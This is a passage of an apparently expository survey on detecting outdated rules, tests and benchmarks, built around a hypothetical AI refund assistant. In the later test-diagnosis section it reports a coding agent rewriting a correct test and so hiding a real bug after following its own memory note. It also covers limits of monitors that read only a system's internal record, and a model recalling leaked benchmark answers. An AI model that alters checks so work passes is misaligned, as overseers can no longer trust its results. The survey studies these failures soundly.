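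Bajaj labelled the incidents alone. A second engineer then independently labelled 20 of them and agreed on every one, which suggests that the class definitions are clear, at least for public incidents. This agreement is weaker evidence that these are the right classes. All six Operational incidents are composites, so no public case supports that class. All five Evaluation incidents were silent, but Bajaj treats silence as part of that class's definition. Bajaj is also inconsistent about silence, describing Operational failures as silent by definition in the abstract but classing them as delayed in the body.

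Under Evaluation failure, the taxonomy lists problems such as test questions that don't match real use and scores that a model has learned to game, but it doesn't list a changed grader or an outdated scoring rule. A team using it would therefore have no obvious place to record the refund shop's problem.

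## Testing whether the specification still serves its purpose

A shop can rule out a faulty update, new customers and a changed grader, and still be enforcing a rule that no longer serves its purpose. The refund rule gives customers what they are owed only if certain facts hold, such as parcels arriving soon after customers order them. The shop can monitor those facts or check whether following the rule still produces the result the shop wants. Requirements engineers have worked on both approaches since the 1990s, mostly for systems without machine learning.

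### Recording assumptions and watching them

Stephen Fickas and Martin Feather proposed watching the facts in *Requirements Monitoring in Dynamic Environments* (1995). The people who write a specification record the assumptions behind it, and someone checks those assumptions while the system runs. A failed assumption is a warning even if the system follows its specification perfectly. For the refund assistant, the record might begin like this:

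| Assumption | Rule that relies on it | Evidence to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Parcels arrive within a few days | The 30 days run from the order date | The courier's delivery dates |
| The order record holds the right date | Every decision based on a purchase's age | A monthly sample, compared with payment records |
| The shop still wants a 30-day limit | The 30-day limit | Written confirmation from the refunds manager |

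*Reconciling System Requirements and Runtime Behavior* (Feather, Fickas and colleagues, 1998) addressed what should happen when a system's behaviour and its requirements no longer match. Twelve years later, Sawyer, Bencomo and colleagues still described research on that question as in its infancy in *Requirements-Aware Systems*. They proposed that a running system should hold its own requirements and assumptions in a form that software and people can query, and suggested that people might benefit more than software. For example, an employee who hears that the courier has slowed could look up every rule that relies on fast delivery.

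Assumptions rarely hold every time, so a monitor needs a tolerance. Souza, Lapouchnian and colleagues (2011), in *Awareness Requirements for Adaptive Systems*, define this tolerance through "awareness requirements", which limit how often another requirement or an assumption may fail. In their main example, an ambulance dispatch service assumes that its communication networks work. The awareness requirement is that this should be true 99% of the time when staff try to receive an emergency call. Other awareness requirements apply to trends, such as one that the success rate in avoiding unnecessary extra ambulances should not fall two months in a row. A trend can reveal a slow decline before the rate crosses any fixed limit.

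The shop could require that 95% of parcels arrive within five days, measured monthly. The courier strike described earlier, which stretched delivery to 17 days, would make the shop miss this target within a month, but the assistant's pass rate under the written rule might not change.

Souza and colleagues tested their monitor on scenarios in which they knew whether each requirement should succeed or fail, and it gave the right answer every time. These tests show that the software follows analysts' instructions, but not whether analysts will think of the assumptions that later fail. The monitor also depends on the program it monitors to report its own successes and failures. If the refund assistant confuses order dates with delivery dates, it will report a wrongly refused refund as a success.

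In one of their examples, an ambulance service wants 60% of ambulances to arrive within 10 minutes and 80% within 15. If it misses these targets, the system sends staff a message and lowers the targets to 50% and 70%, so that it won't send another message unless performance gets worse. This is a reasonable way to limit alarms, but if managers also judge the service by the lowered targets, they are using a standard that was changed to fit its performance, like a refund rule written to fit June's outputs.

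### From a failed assumption to a doubtful rule

An alarm about delivery times is more useful if the shop knows which design decision it calls into question. To make that link, *Towards Requirements Aware Systems* (Welsh, Sawyer and Bencomo, 2011) attaches "claims" to design choices. A claim records an uncertain assumption that led a designer to prefer one option over another.

Their short companion paper, *Run-time Resolution of Uncertainty*, uses a robot vacuum cleaner as an example. Cleaning at night saves energy, but someone might trip over the robot. Cleaning when the apartment is empty avoids this but costs more. The designer chooses night cleaning, claiming that nobody will trip because the family is asleep and the robot is easy to see and has a warning light. If sensors then detect people walking around at night, the claim fails, and the program puts the tripping hazard back into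 its calculation and compares the two options again.

Welsh and colleagues tried the method on a simulated network of flood sensors. The designers had assumed that one way of connecting the sensors was too risky when a flood was near, because a few sensor failures could split the network. When the system could revise such assumptions, the network typically lasted about 5% longer than when they were fixed. Welsh and colleagues were unsure whether this small gain justified the added complexity.

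In *Requirements Evolution* (2011), Ali, Dalpiaz and colleagues consider assumptions that connect one requirement to another. In their example, a shopping mall wants customers to go to the cash desks near closing time. Its designers assume that customers will go if the system notifies them and shows them the way. The system can show a map or give spoken directions, and it can learn which works better. But if customers receive the notice and the directions and still don't go, changing how the system gives directions won't help. The software should then ask the designers to revise the requirements, perhaps by adding a reminder. If customers often go to the desks without directions, the designers can consider removing the requirement to give them. Ali and colleagues propose this approach but leave the algorithms for future work.

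A rule can also become outdated when an assumption behind it starts to fail more or less often. In *Runtime Monitoring and Resolution of Probabilistic Obstacles to System Goals* (2017), Cailliau and van Lamsweerde point out that designers estimate the frequency of adverse conditions before a system is in use, and these estimates may be wrong or become outdated. Their method counts how often each condition occurs, calculates the effect on the system's main goals, and switches to another countermeasure if a goal is met less often than required.

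Suppose the shop wants at least 95% of customers to have two weeks with their goods before the refund limit expires. Domestic customers have four weeks, but foreign ones have only nine days. If the share of orders going abroad rises from 3% to 30%, the share of customers with enough time falls from 97% to 70%. The rule then no longer meets the shop's goal, even though neither the rule nor the courier has changed and the assistant may apply the rule correctly every time.

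### Measuring whether obedience helps

Developers can monitor only the assumptions that someone has written down. In *Requirements-driven evolution of sociotechnical systems via probabilistic reasoning and hill climbing*, Dell'Anna, Dalpiaz and Dastani (2019) start from the results instead. They draw a tree that links rules to the objectives they are supposed to serve. The tree contains many unstated assumptions, including that the system will obey each rule and that obeying it will help achieve the objective.

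The system's logs provide the evidence. Each row records the context, whether the system obeyed or violated each rule or had disabled it, and whether it met each objective. Dell’Anna and colleagues use the rows to train a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables pointing to it. Two measures then matter most for diagnosis:

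- Obedience: P(rule obeyed | context) − P(rule violated | context)
- Contribution: P(objective met | rule obeyed, context) − P(objective met | rule violated, context)

Both range from −1 to +1. If a rule is always in force and the system obeys it 94% of the time, the first value is 0.94 − 0.06 = 0.88. At 86%, it is 0.72. A low first value means the system often breaks the rule, or the rule was switched off much of the time, since a disabled rule counts as neither obeyed nor violated. A contribution of zero or less means the system meets the objective no more often when it obeys the rule than when it breaks it.

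If obedience is low and contribution is positive, the system probably needs repair. If obedience is high and contribution is zero or negative, the system is following a rule that doesn't help, and no test against the specification will reveal this. If both are low, forcing the system to obey would achieve nothing or make things worse.

The June figures from the two-by-two rescoring show why the context matters. Suppose the objective is for each customer to get the decision the shop now wants, which means a 45-day limit. The assistant followed the old 30-day rule in 860 conversations and made the right decision in 855 of them. It broke the old rule in 140 conversations and made the right decision in 70 of them.

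| June conversations | Number | Obedience to the 30-day rule | Contribution of the 30-day rule |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 1,000 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| Purchases 31 to 45 days old | 75 | −0.87 | −1.00 |
| Other purchases | 925 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

Across all purchases, the outdated rule still looks useful because the old and new limits give the same answer for most of them. The fault appears only when the shop looks separately at purchases between 31 and 45 days old, where it should have granted every refund but refused some. To find the problem with this measure, someone has to suspect that the age of the purchase matters or search through many possible contexts.

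### The traffic simulation

Dell'Anna and colleagues tested their method on simulated traffic in a German town with 450 streets. The goals are short delays, few accidents, and few complaints from users of a central navigation service. The rules concern the navigation service and how junctions control traffic. Even this small model contains 46 implicit assumptions for each of four contexts (day or night, in normal or extreme weather), or 184 in total. The researchers trained the network on about 4.6 million log rows.

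One rule, intended to reduce delays, requires more than 10% of vehicles to use the central navigation service. By day in extreme weather, its contribution to the delay target was −0.25, so the town met the target less often when enough vehicles used the service. At night the contribution was almost zero, because the town almost always met the target anyway. Another rule, that users should receive a route from the service, contributed −0.01 to keeping complaints low on a normal day and 0.51 on a normal night.

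The paper's main example of a harmful requirement uses a third measure, which compares having a rule with not having it:

P(all objectives met | rule active, context) − P(all objectives met | rule disabled, context)

The result for the adaptive version of the navigation service was −0.7867 at night in normal weather. It was negative because the service sends some vehicles to explore less crowded roads. At night there is little congestion to avoid, so these detours only add travel time. The designer could switch the service off at night.

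That explanation is plausible, but the paper's other figures give reason to doubt the number. They imply that on normal nights the town met its five objectives about 100%, 92%, 98%, 100% and 87% of the time. If the objectives succeed or fail independently, the town met all five about 78.7% of the time. The subtraction would give −0.787 if the adaptive service was almost never active in the night data and the software entered zero for the missing case. The service's obedience score in that context is also exactly zero, which is expected if it was never active.

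The score for managing junctions supports the same conclusion. It is +0.787, which should mean that the town did far better with junction management than without it. But all 12 combinations of rules that the paper allows include junction management, so there should be no cases without it to compare. The number of rows with the adaptive service active at night would settle the matter, but the paper doesn't report it. Anyone using these measures should print the number of cases used to calculate each probability.

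Dell'Anna and colleagues also let a program revise the rules. It searched 84 assignments of rules to contexts for one with a good enough chance of meeting all the objectives. With the easiest target, their best method needed 1.8 steps on average, compared with about 15 for three methods that ignored the logs. Reversing 20% of the obedience records at random made little difference, but real errors are often less random. For example, a grader with an outdated refund limit is wrong about the same purchases every time. The program can also choose only among rules already in the model, so it would never propose 45 days if nobody had listed it.

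### Where the comparison misleads

Conversations in which a system obeys a rule may differ in other ways from those in which it breaks it. Suppose the refund assistant should ask for a photo before refunding damaged goods, to prevent fraud. It often skips this step for cheap items, which attract less fraud anyway:

| | Fraudulent refunds with a photo | Fraudulent refunds without a photo |
|---|---:|---:|
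| Cheap items | 1 of 100 | 6 of 300 |
| Expensive items | 24 of 300 | 12 of 100 |
| All items | 25 of 400 (6.3%) | 18 of 400 (4.5%) |

Asking for a photo reduces fraud from 2% to 1% for cheap items and from 12% to 8% for expensive ones. But in the combined figures, the rule appears to increase fraud. Adding the price to the context solves this problem, but the shop can only add differences it knows about and records. The traffic model records only time and weather as contexts. It also has no direct links between objectives or between neighbouring rules, which Dell'Anna and colleagues acknowledge may affect the conclusions drawn from the model.

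If a system never breaks a rule, there is no second group to compare, and if it rarely does, that group is small. When the assistant refuses every refund after day 30, the shop can't tell from the logs what would have happened if it had granted some. The shop could learn more from exceptions its staff make, or from a trial in which it grants late refunds to a random tenth of the customers who ask. Choosing them at random also avoids the confounding in the photo example. Such a trial would be hard to justify for a rule that prevents injuries.

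Some objectives are also hard to measure. Sawyer and colleagues note that requirements can be imprecise, or can concern a result that no single measurement captures. Ali and colleagues give the example of a customer who looks at an advertised product but may not be interested in it. A poor substitute measure can make breaking a useful rule look beneficial. If the shop measures success by the absence of complaints, nearly any limit on refunds will look harmful and granting undeserved refunds will look beneficial, because hardly anyone complains about receiving money.

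When a harm is rare, the measure can be correct and still make a valuable rule look unimportant. Suppose obeying a rule reduces the chance of a serious privacy breach from 1 in 10,000 conversations to 1 in 100,000. The contribution is only 0.00009, but if a breach costs $1 million, the rule saves an average of $90 per conversation. The difference may also be too small to detect in the logs, because 1,000 conversations that break the rule have about a 90% chance of containing no breach. For such rules, the shop needs evidence from known incidents, deliberate tests or an analysis of how the harm occurs.

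Finally, people may want a rule for its own sake. The shop might require the assistant to tell customers that they are talking to a machine, even if this lowers satisfaction scores. If the shop thinks it owes customers the truth, honesty is part of what it needs the assistant to achieve, and the lower scores don't count against the rule. The people responsible should decide whether a rule is a means or an end, and record that decision along with the rule.

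### What a system's own record cannot settle

All of these checks need information about results, and the system may not have it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, argue that in some cases no monitor confined to a system's internal record can certify that the system still serves its goal. In their terms, drift means a gap between the goal the system is actually pursuing and the one that the responsible person or institution has set. The argument has four parts:

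- The internal record contains everything the system can read, including its inputs, internal states, outputs and logs.
- The monitor bases its verdict only on that record and its own fixed settings.
- Two situations are possible in which the record is identical, but the system has drifted in one and not in the other.
- To certify the absence of drift, the monitor must answer "no drift" in every situation without drift and in no others.

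The monitor receives the same record in both situations, so it must give the same answer, which is wrong in one of them. A second monitor that reads the same record doesn't help. Neither does a more capable one, because the proof doesn't depend on how the monitor works.

Li and colleagues illustrate the argument with a coding agent that has to update one particular service. The agent connects through an alias, a name that stands for an address. The alias may lead to the right service or to a different one that gives identical responses, and the agent cannot tell which from anything it can read.

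The refund assistant can be in the same position. Its goal is to grant refunds on the shop's current terms, its record gives a limit of 30 days, and it refuses a refund on day 38. The limit may still be 30 days, or a manager may have approved 45 days that morning without telling anyone who maintains the assistant. The monitor can't tell which is true, even though it can read the assistant's outputs and reasoning as well as its inputs. This resembles the earlier result that unlabelled inputs can't reveal a pure concept shift.

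The proof is valid, so the dispute is over whether two such situations can occur in a given deployment. Li and colleagues accept that someone has to establish this case by case. A program can check whether code compiles without information about the outside world, but a refund assistant with no access to the shop's decisions clearly lacks the information it needs.

Outside evidence removes the difficulty if it distinguishes cases that have the same record. According to Li and colleagues, a correct verdict is possible if and only if all situations with the same record and the same outside evidence have the same answer. For the coding agent, an authenticated identity for the service is enough. In other cases, a literature search can show whether a cited paper exists, and reliable labels can show whether a classifier's answers were right.

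More information isn't always enough to tell whether the shop meant to change its limit. A signed decision can show this, but the help pages can't. The shop could give the assistant an authenticated copy of the current terms, and ordinary software could then check the assistant's refund decisions against them. Someone would still have to keep that copy up to date.

The result is also limited by its strict definition of certification, which allows no false alarms and no missed cases. Monitors that read only internal records can still detect many faults, such as an assistant that contradicts its own prompt. With a sample of reliable labels, the shop can also estimate the assistant's error rate, which is often all it needs.

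Li and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program will keep its goal forever. Their proof constructs programs that change their goal if and only if another program eventually stops, and Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can always determine whether a program will stop. This rules out a universal guarantee in advance, but not checks over a fixed period or guarantees for restricted kinds of system.

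Li and colleagues conclude more broadly that human judgement is a structural requirement for AI systems that serve people. The proofs alone don't establish this, because a database or a sensor can supply the missing fact. The conclusion also depends on their assumption that only people or institutions have the authority to set the goal. That assumption is reasonable for a shop's refund policy, but it doesn't follow from the mathematics.

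### How far machine learning has adopted these methods

Most of the evidence for assumption monitoring comes from simulations and constructed scenarios, although Cailliau and van Lamsweerde did a preliminary evaluation on parts of a real ambulance dispatching system. None of these studies involved a language model.

The work from 2025 and 2026 discussed here has adopted the ideas more than the monitoring. Bennaceur and colleagues trace failures to wrong assumptions, but their method starts after a failure, whereas an assumption monitor is meant to warn before one. The monitoring that Dolin and colleagues recommend for medical AI can show that results have worsened, but it doesn't directly check the reasons behind a rule. Few AI health tools have a plan even for this kind of monitoring.

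Li and colleagues ran no new experiments, and they do not settle when an existing record is enough or whether intermediate checks are worth the effort. That effort will vary widely. Comparing the courier's delivery dates with the refund rule once a month takes little work, while finding out whether a general-purpose assistant's advice helped people could require following those people for months.

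## Deciding whether a failed test shows a bug or an obsolete test

Software developers have long faced a simpler version of this problem. An automated test runs part of a program on a fixed input and compares the result with an expected one, so it works as a small piece of specification. Suppose the refund shop also has an ordinary program that applies the time limit, and a test that checks that the program refuses a refund on day 38. If the test fails, the program may have a bug. But if the shop has extended the limit to 45 days and a developer has updated the program, the program is right and the test is obsolete.

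Tools that automatically repair broken tests usually assume that the test is at fault. This assumption is safe only after someone has ruled out a bug, so it helps to know how often failures come from bugs and how often from obsolete tests.

### How developers resolved failed tests

Labuschagne, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2017), in *Measuring the Cost of Regression Testing in Practice*, studied 61 open-source Java projects that used Travis CI, a service that runs a project's tests whenever a developer submits changes. About 18% of these runs, called builds, failed at least one test. The researchers reran 935 failing builds three times each, choosing only builds that were the single failure between two passing builds. For 120 of them (13%), the three reruns did not all give the same result, so the researchers classed them as "flaky", meaning that they failed at random.

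For the other 815 failures, the researchers inferred the cause from what developers changed to make the tests pass again. Developers changed only the program in 58.7% of cases, only the tests in 19.3%, and both in 22.0%. The researchers counted program-only changes as bugs and test-only changes as incorrect or obsolete tests. When developers changed both, about 30% of the changed lines were in test files, so the researchers attributed 30% of those cases to the tests and the rest to bugs. The study's main result is therefore that 74% of the failures came from bugs and 26% from incorrect or obsolete tests.

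Counting lines is a rough way to divide the mixed group, because a developer who fixes a bug may also add a long test for it. The tests were at fault in 19% of failures if every mixed case was a bug, and in 41% if none was. Some random failures probably remain in the data, because a build that failed once and then passed all three reruns didn't count as flaky.

The method also records developers' decisions, which may be wrong. If a developer mistakes a bug for an intended change and edits the test, the study counts that case in the 26%. On the other hand, developers who update a test together with the program never see it fail, so the study misses those obsolete tests.

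The "incorrect or obsolete" category includes more than tests with outdated expectations. Labuschagne and colleagues inspected seven tests that had needed repairs but had never found a bug, and only one had failed because the program's functions had changed. Two had interfered with other tests, one failed at random, one was new and had never worked, and one failed because a developer had merged changes too early. They couldn't explain the last one. We can't estimate a percentage from seven hand-picked tests, but the share of tests that were obsolete in the strict sense may be well below 26%.

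The study's figures also show that it matters what developers had changed just before the failure:

| Changed before the failure | Share of failures | Of these, fixed by changing only the tests |
|---|---:|---:|
| Program only | 58.2% | 10% |
| Program and tests | 33.5% | 28% |
| Tests only | 8.3% | 46% |

### Combining a base rate with evidence

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should move someone from a base rate like 26%. Let O be an incorrect or obsolete test, B a bug and E the evidence. Then

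P(O | E) = P(E | O) · P(O) / [P(E | O) · P(O) + P(E | B) · P(B)]

Suppose the evidence is a developer's note saying that the program's new behaviour is intended. Such a note accompanies 80% of the failures that come from obsolete tests and 10% of those that come from bugs. (Both likelihoods are invented.) With the Java base rate,

P(O | E) = 0.80 · 0.26 / (0.80 · 0.26 + 0.10 · 0.74) = 0.208 / 0.282 ≈ 74%

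The note raises the chance of an obsolete test from 26% to 74%, and without a note the chance falls to about 7%. Out of 1,000 failures, 282 would come with a note, and 74 of those would be bugs. A team that edited the test whenever there was a note would therefore hide a bug in about one in four of those cases.

You can update the 74% in the same way with a second piece of evidence, provided the two pieces are independent given the cause. For example, a release announcement copied from the developer's note fails this condition and should not change the estimate.

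The answer also depends heavily on how often failed tests reveal bugs, which varies a great deal between settings. Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, used language models to write tests for proposed changes to Meta's software, and kept those that passed on the old code and failed on the new. Such a failure shows that behaviour has changed, but the engineer may have intended the change. After screening out unlikely candidates, the researchers showed 41 cases to engineers, who confirmed eight as bugs, including four that would have caused serious failures.

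So about 80% of the cases were not confirmed bugs. The invented note would raise the chance of a false alarm from that rate to 97%. It would raise the table's 10% rate, for failures that followed a change to the program alone, to just under half. The likelihoods would probably also differ between these settings.

### Learning to recognise false alarms

A program can learn to separate bugs from other causes if it has enough past failures with known causes. A decision tree, for instance, sorts each new failure through a series of checks. But the same signs can have different causes in another project, or in the same project a few months later.

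In *Why Did the Test Execution Fail?*, Jordan, Foth and colleagues (2022) found both bugs and obsolete tests behind failures in five projects that test car software on equipment simulating the rest of the car. Between 77% and 91% of the failures that testers had labelled were not caused by defects in the software. The causes included faulty hardware, wrong simulation models, badly written tests and outdated test specifications. One project had a separate label for specification problems and used it for 6.1% of its failures.

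The method extends one that Herzig and Nagappan used to detect false test alarms in two Microsoft products. Each test consists of steps that can pass or fail, and the program looks for patterns such as "when step 2 passes, the cause is usually hardware". It keeps a pattern if the step results and the cause occur together in at least 3% of past failures, and if at least 80% of the past failures with those step results had that cause. If no pattern fits a new failure, the program makes no prediction.

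Depending on the project, 54% to 87% of the predictions were correct, and the program identified the right cause for 29% to 57% of the failures. In every project, at least 88% of the patterns were in use for less than a tenth of the study period. Training on the last one to three months worked best, because older failures often had causes that someone had since fixed.

Among groups of failures with identical step results, 18% to 50% also contained conflicting labels. Some of these conflicts arose because testers interpreted the labels differently. In others, testers had used information that wasn't in the step results, so a better learning method couldn't recover it from the same data.

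### Language models as judges of failed tests

Language models can use more of that information. At Meta, a group of models read each test, its failure, the code change and the change's apparent purpose, then rated how likely the failure was to reveal a bug. This reduced human review by about 70%. When the models were confident that a failure was a false alarm, they were right more than 98% of the time, but Becker and colleagues point out that this figure means little. Nearly all the failures were false alarms, so a program that called every failure a false alarm would have scored about as well.

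The researchers also recorded patterns that suggested a real bug. If a developer only meant to reorganise the code, any change in its behaviour is suspicious. It is also suspicious if a value switches from true to false when nobody has edited the expression that defines it.

When a case still looked doubtful, they described the changed behaviour to the engineer and asked whether it was expected. Dismissing a false alarm took a few minutes at most. The refund shop could likewise tell its refunds manager that the assistant used to refuse refunds on day 38 and now grants them, and ask whether that is intended.

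An AI agent that decides for itself whether a failed test is obsolete can apply a base rate from earlier failures to a case it doesn't fit. In an experiment in *The Memory Trap* (2026), a coding agent repaired ten obsolete tests in a row and wrote itself a note to update the test whenever a function from an outside supplier changed. It then encountered a correct test that failed because a real bug stopped a transaction with one sign of fraud from triggering a review. The agent hid the bug in all 12 runs with a note and in none of the 12 runs without one.

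In one of the runs with a note, the agent first tried to repair the program and rewrote the test only after finding that it had no permission to edit the code, so it had recognised the bug. All ten earlier failures had come from obsolete tests, which was a reason to expect another, but the note was written as a rule without exceptions.

### Obsolete tests that still pass

All of these methods start from a failed test, but an obsolete test can still pass. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from jsoup, a Java library for reading web pages. Its developers changed where jsoup puts line breaks. One test removed all line breaks before comparing the output with the expected text, so it kept passing but no longer checked the behaviour that had changed.

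Shang and colleagues gave coding agents 314 real code changes from ten Java projects and asked them to update the tests. Of the tests that the original developers had updated, the agents found 68% of those that failed but only 42% of those that still passed. The agents mostly ran the tests and repaired whatever failed. The models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

Only 31% of the agents' edits in the second category matched the developers' own. This probably understates the agents' accuracy, since an agent gets no credit for finding an obsolete test that the developers overlooked. The agents were told that the code was right and the tests might be outdated, so the experiment measures how well they find obsolete tests, but not how well they handle the harder question of whether the test or the program is wrong.

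### Specifications left behind by the code

Written specifications can become outdated in the same way, and often nothing fails when they do. In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026), developers who have AI agents write code from specifications report two problems. The agent departs from the specification, or later changes to the code make the specification outdated. The tools in the study's sample address the first problem.

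Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, tested whether language models could find outdated statements in a personal collection of documents and scripts that AI agents edited every day. A single audit by Claude Sonnet 5.5 found about half of 47 known outdated statements, and three audits together found 64%. At least 93% of the findings in each audit were correct. An earlier audit by a language model had supplied 22 of the 47 statements, so the test probably favoured the method.

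Nine audits with three models together found 30 of the 37 statements that contradicted another current file, but only two of the five that only the change history could expose. By that pattern, an audit would fairly easily find a 30-day rule that conflicts with the help pages, but not a new limit that nobody had written down.

The study also suggests that a better model can make a rule unnecessary. The collection had accumulated rules and automatic checks against the agents' past mistakes. Sonnet 5.5 completed four replays of those mistakes, and in three of them the mistake didn't recur without its fix. Only one of those three replays both removed a written rule and put the model in the situation the rule was meant for, so the evidence is weak.

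Checking the facts a document depends on finds more problems than comparing its old and new text. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) tests ways of finding outdated instructions for AI agents. Comparing old and new text found 30% of the problems, and a single reading by a language model found 45%. The paper's own tool, SkillGuard, extracts what each document requires of its environment and checks whether those requirements still hold. It found 76%. None of these three methods raised a false alarm. Carrying out the instructions in full found every problem but requires a complete working environment.

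When a specification and a program disagree, someone has to decide which is wrong. *Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026) derives questions and answers from the code, such as the size of a discount, and has a language model answer the same questions from the specification alone. If the answers differ, the method treats the specification as wrong. This is useful for documenting an old program, but if the program has a bug, the method would add the bug to the specification. *CASCADE* (2026) generates tests to find mismatches between code and its documentation, and is designed to avoid false alarms even if it misses some mismatches as a result.

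In *The Spec Growth Engine*, Grabowski (2026) proposes blocking any code change that makes the specification out of date. Only structural problems block a change, such as a source file that no specification covers. If no test confirms a behaviour that the specification requires, the developer just gets a warning. A program that grants refunds until day 45 could therefore pass even if the specification sets a 30-day limit. The agent that changes the code also drafts the matching change to the specification, and a person must approve any change to the behaviour promised to users.

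### What carries over to AI systems

The refund shop can ask whether a change was intended and watch for obsolete tests that still pass. It should be more careful about applying the numbers and the method of classifying failures.

The first difficulty is that the assistant's outputs are random. Suppose it wrongly refuses a particular refund in 30% of runs. Three reruns would give mixed results 63% of the time. If the shop followed the rule that Labuschagne and colleagues used, it would then discard a real fault as flaky, so it has to compare failure rates instead.

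Most answers in a conversation also have no exact expected wording. A Java test can compare two values, but a test of a refund conversation needs a grader, and the test may fail because the grader made a mistake.

In the Java study, the developers' fix indicated the cause of a failure because they could edit both the program and its tests. The shop can't edit its vendor's model. If an update makes the assistant worse and the shop compensates by rewriting its prompt, classifying the failure by its fix would attribute it to the prompt instead of the update.

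The 26% comes from Java projects of the early 2010s, so it shouldn't be used as a base rate for AI systems. In the two-by-two rescoring, 70 of the shop's 140 failures in June were refunds that the 45-day rule allows. All 70 had the same cause, so counting them separately would exaggerate how often the shop's rules go out of date. Labuschagne and colleagues avoided much of this problem by counting failed builds, 64% of which contained more than one failed test.

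The shop could keep its own record of diagnosed causes. If 10 of 40 turned out to be outdated rules, its base rate would be 25%, with a 95% interval of about 14% to 40%. With evidence as strong as the invented note, the chance of an outdated rule would then be between 57% and 84%, which is still too uncertain to skip asking the refunds manager.

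## Documented cases of evaluation criteria that went out of date

Few companies publish a record of what caused their failed tests. The best-documented cases come from medicine and from public benchmarks, which are shared sets of test questions for comparing AI models. People often call any criterion they have stopped trusting "outdated", but the word covers four different faults. The refund shop's test questions could have any of them:

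- Expired: the answers were right in January and became wrong when the shop moved to 45 days.
- Wrong from the start: the answers count the 30 days from the order date, which never gave foreign customers enough time.
- Saturated: every assistant the shop might buy passes nearly all the questions, so the results no longer help it choose.
- Leaked: the shop put its test conversations online, a vendor trained a model on them, and the model now recalls the answers instead of working them out.

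Strictly speaking, only an expired criterion is outdated. Scores from before an answer expired are still valid, but if the answer was always wrong, the old scores are wrong too. A saturated or leaked test needs new questions, because its answers may all be correct already.

### Expired answers in factual benchmarks

Outdated criteria are easiest to see in questions about facts that change. SelfAware, a set of questions from 2023, gives China as the most populous country, but by 2025 the right answer was India. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked for such answers in five popular benchmarks. They used a language model to pick out questions whose factual answers can change, then a program to search the web for the current answers on 18 and 19 July 2025. They compared these with the benchmarks' answers and with the answers of eight models from 2023 and 2024.

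| Benchmark | Year | Time-sensitive questions | Outdated answers among these | Outdated answers among all questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 2.2% | 37.1% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 13.8% | 63.8% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 10.2% | 24.2% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 19.6% | 36.9% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 11.2% | 28.3% | 3.2% |

The last column multiplies the two before it, and it gives a less alarming picture than the share of outdated answers alone.

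Models lost points for giving the current answer on 7.6% to 24.1% of the time-sensitive questions, depending on the model and the benchmark. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate on four of the five benchmarks. This lowered its total score by between 0.4 percentage points on TriviaQA and 4.5 on TruthfulQA. Correcting the benchmarks' answers would raise its score by less than that, because it would also lose credit for any outdated answers it had given.

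The reported shares of outdated answers are probably too high. People checked 105 of the program's lookups and found that about 10% were wrong. A wrong lookup will usually differ from the benchmark's answer, so that answer gets counted as outdated. The study also didn't check whether each answer was right when the benchmark came out. SelfAware reuses questions from older datasets, so some of its answers may have been outdated before its release.

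The BoolQ figure is especially doubtful. GPT-4o-mini matched the current answer on 77.8% of BoolQ's time-sensitive questions. If 63.8% of the benchmark's answers were outdated, the model must have been marked wrong for giving the current answer on at least 41.6% of the questions, but the paper reports 17.1%. The outdated shares for BoolQ and Natural Questions also equal, to two decimal places, the paper's accuracy figures for Qwen2.5-14B on the same benchmarks, which suggests a copying error.

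BoolQ also shows that whether a test is out of date depends on its purpose. It supplies a passage with each question, and some passages are as outdated as the answers. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B agreed with current facts 2.7 percentage points more often than with the benchmark when it answered without the passage, but 12.2 points less often when it was given the passage. Jiang and colleagues regard this as a further problem with old benchmarks, which is right if the purpose is to test knowledge of the world. But if it is to test whether a model can read a passage, the answer in the passage is still correct.

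By the time of the study, TriviaQA was eight years old and SelfAware was two, and nobody had systematically updated any of the five benchmarks. Researchers kept using them, and four of the five together received about 3,500 citations in 2024.

### SWE-bench Verified

The best-known recent case of a company abandoning a benchmark involves SWE-bench, and the problem was not expired answers. In SWE-bench, which dates from 2023, a model receives a bug report from an open-source Python project and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to repair the code without seeing the tests. Some tests come from the developers' own fix and check that the bug is gone, while others check that the rest of the program still works. Some tasks were unfair, so OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks. It released the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024.

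OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark 18 months after releasing it. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were limiting progress. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and another team checked any problem they found.

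The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that a correct fix didn't need. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that the bug report never mentions, so a model that fixed the bug with a differently named function failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One task described a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests covered three.
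- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

OpenAI chose tasks that its model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But it amounts to 82 of the 500 tasks. A model that failed only those 82 would score 83.6%, and the best score was already 80.9%.

The same arithmetic helps explain why a fault present from the start attracted so much attention in 2026. If a model solves a third of the tasks, 82 faulty tasks can account for at most a quarter of its failures, but if it solves 80.9%, they could account for most of its failures. A test can therefore seem outdated when only the models have changed.

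OpenAI also found that answers had leaked. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible, which account for 6.2 points. One of them, a task on the Django software, required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description didn't ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail, recalled from memory, that Django had added the parameter around version 4.1. This one example doesn't prove that the model solved all 31 tasks from memory.

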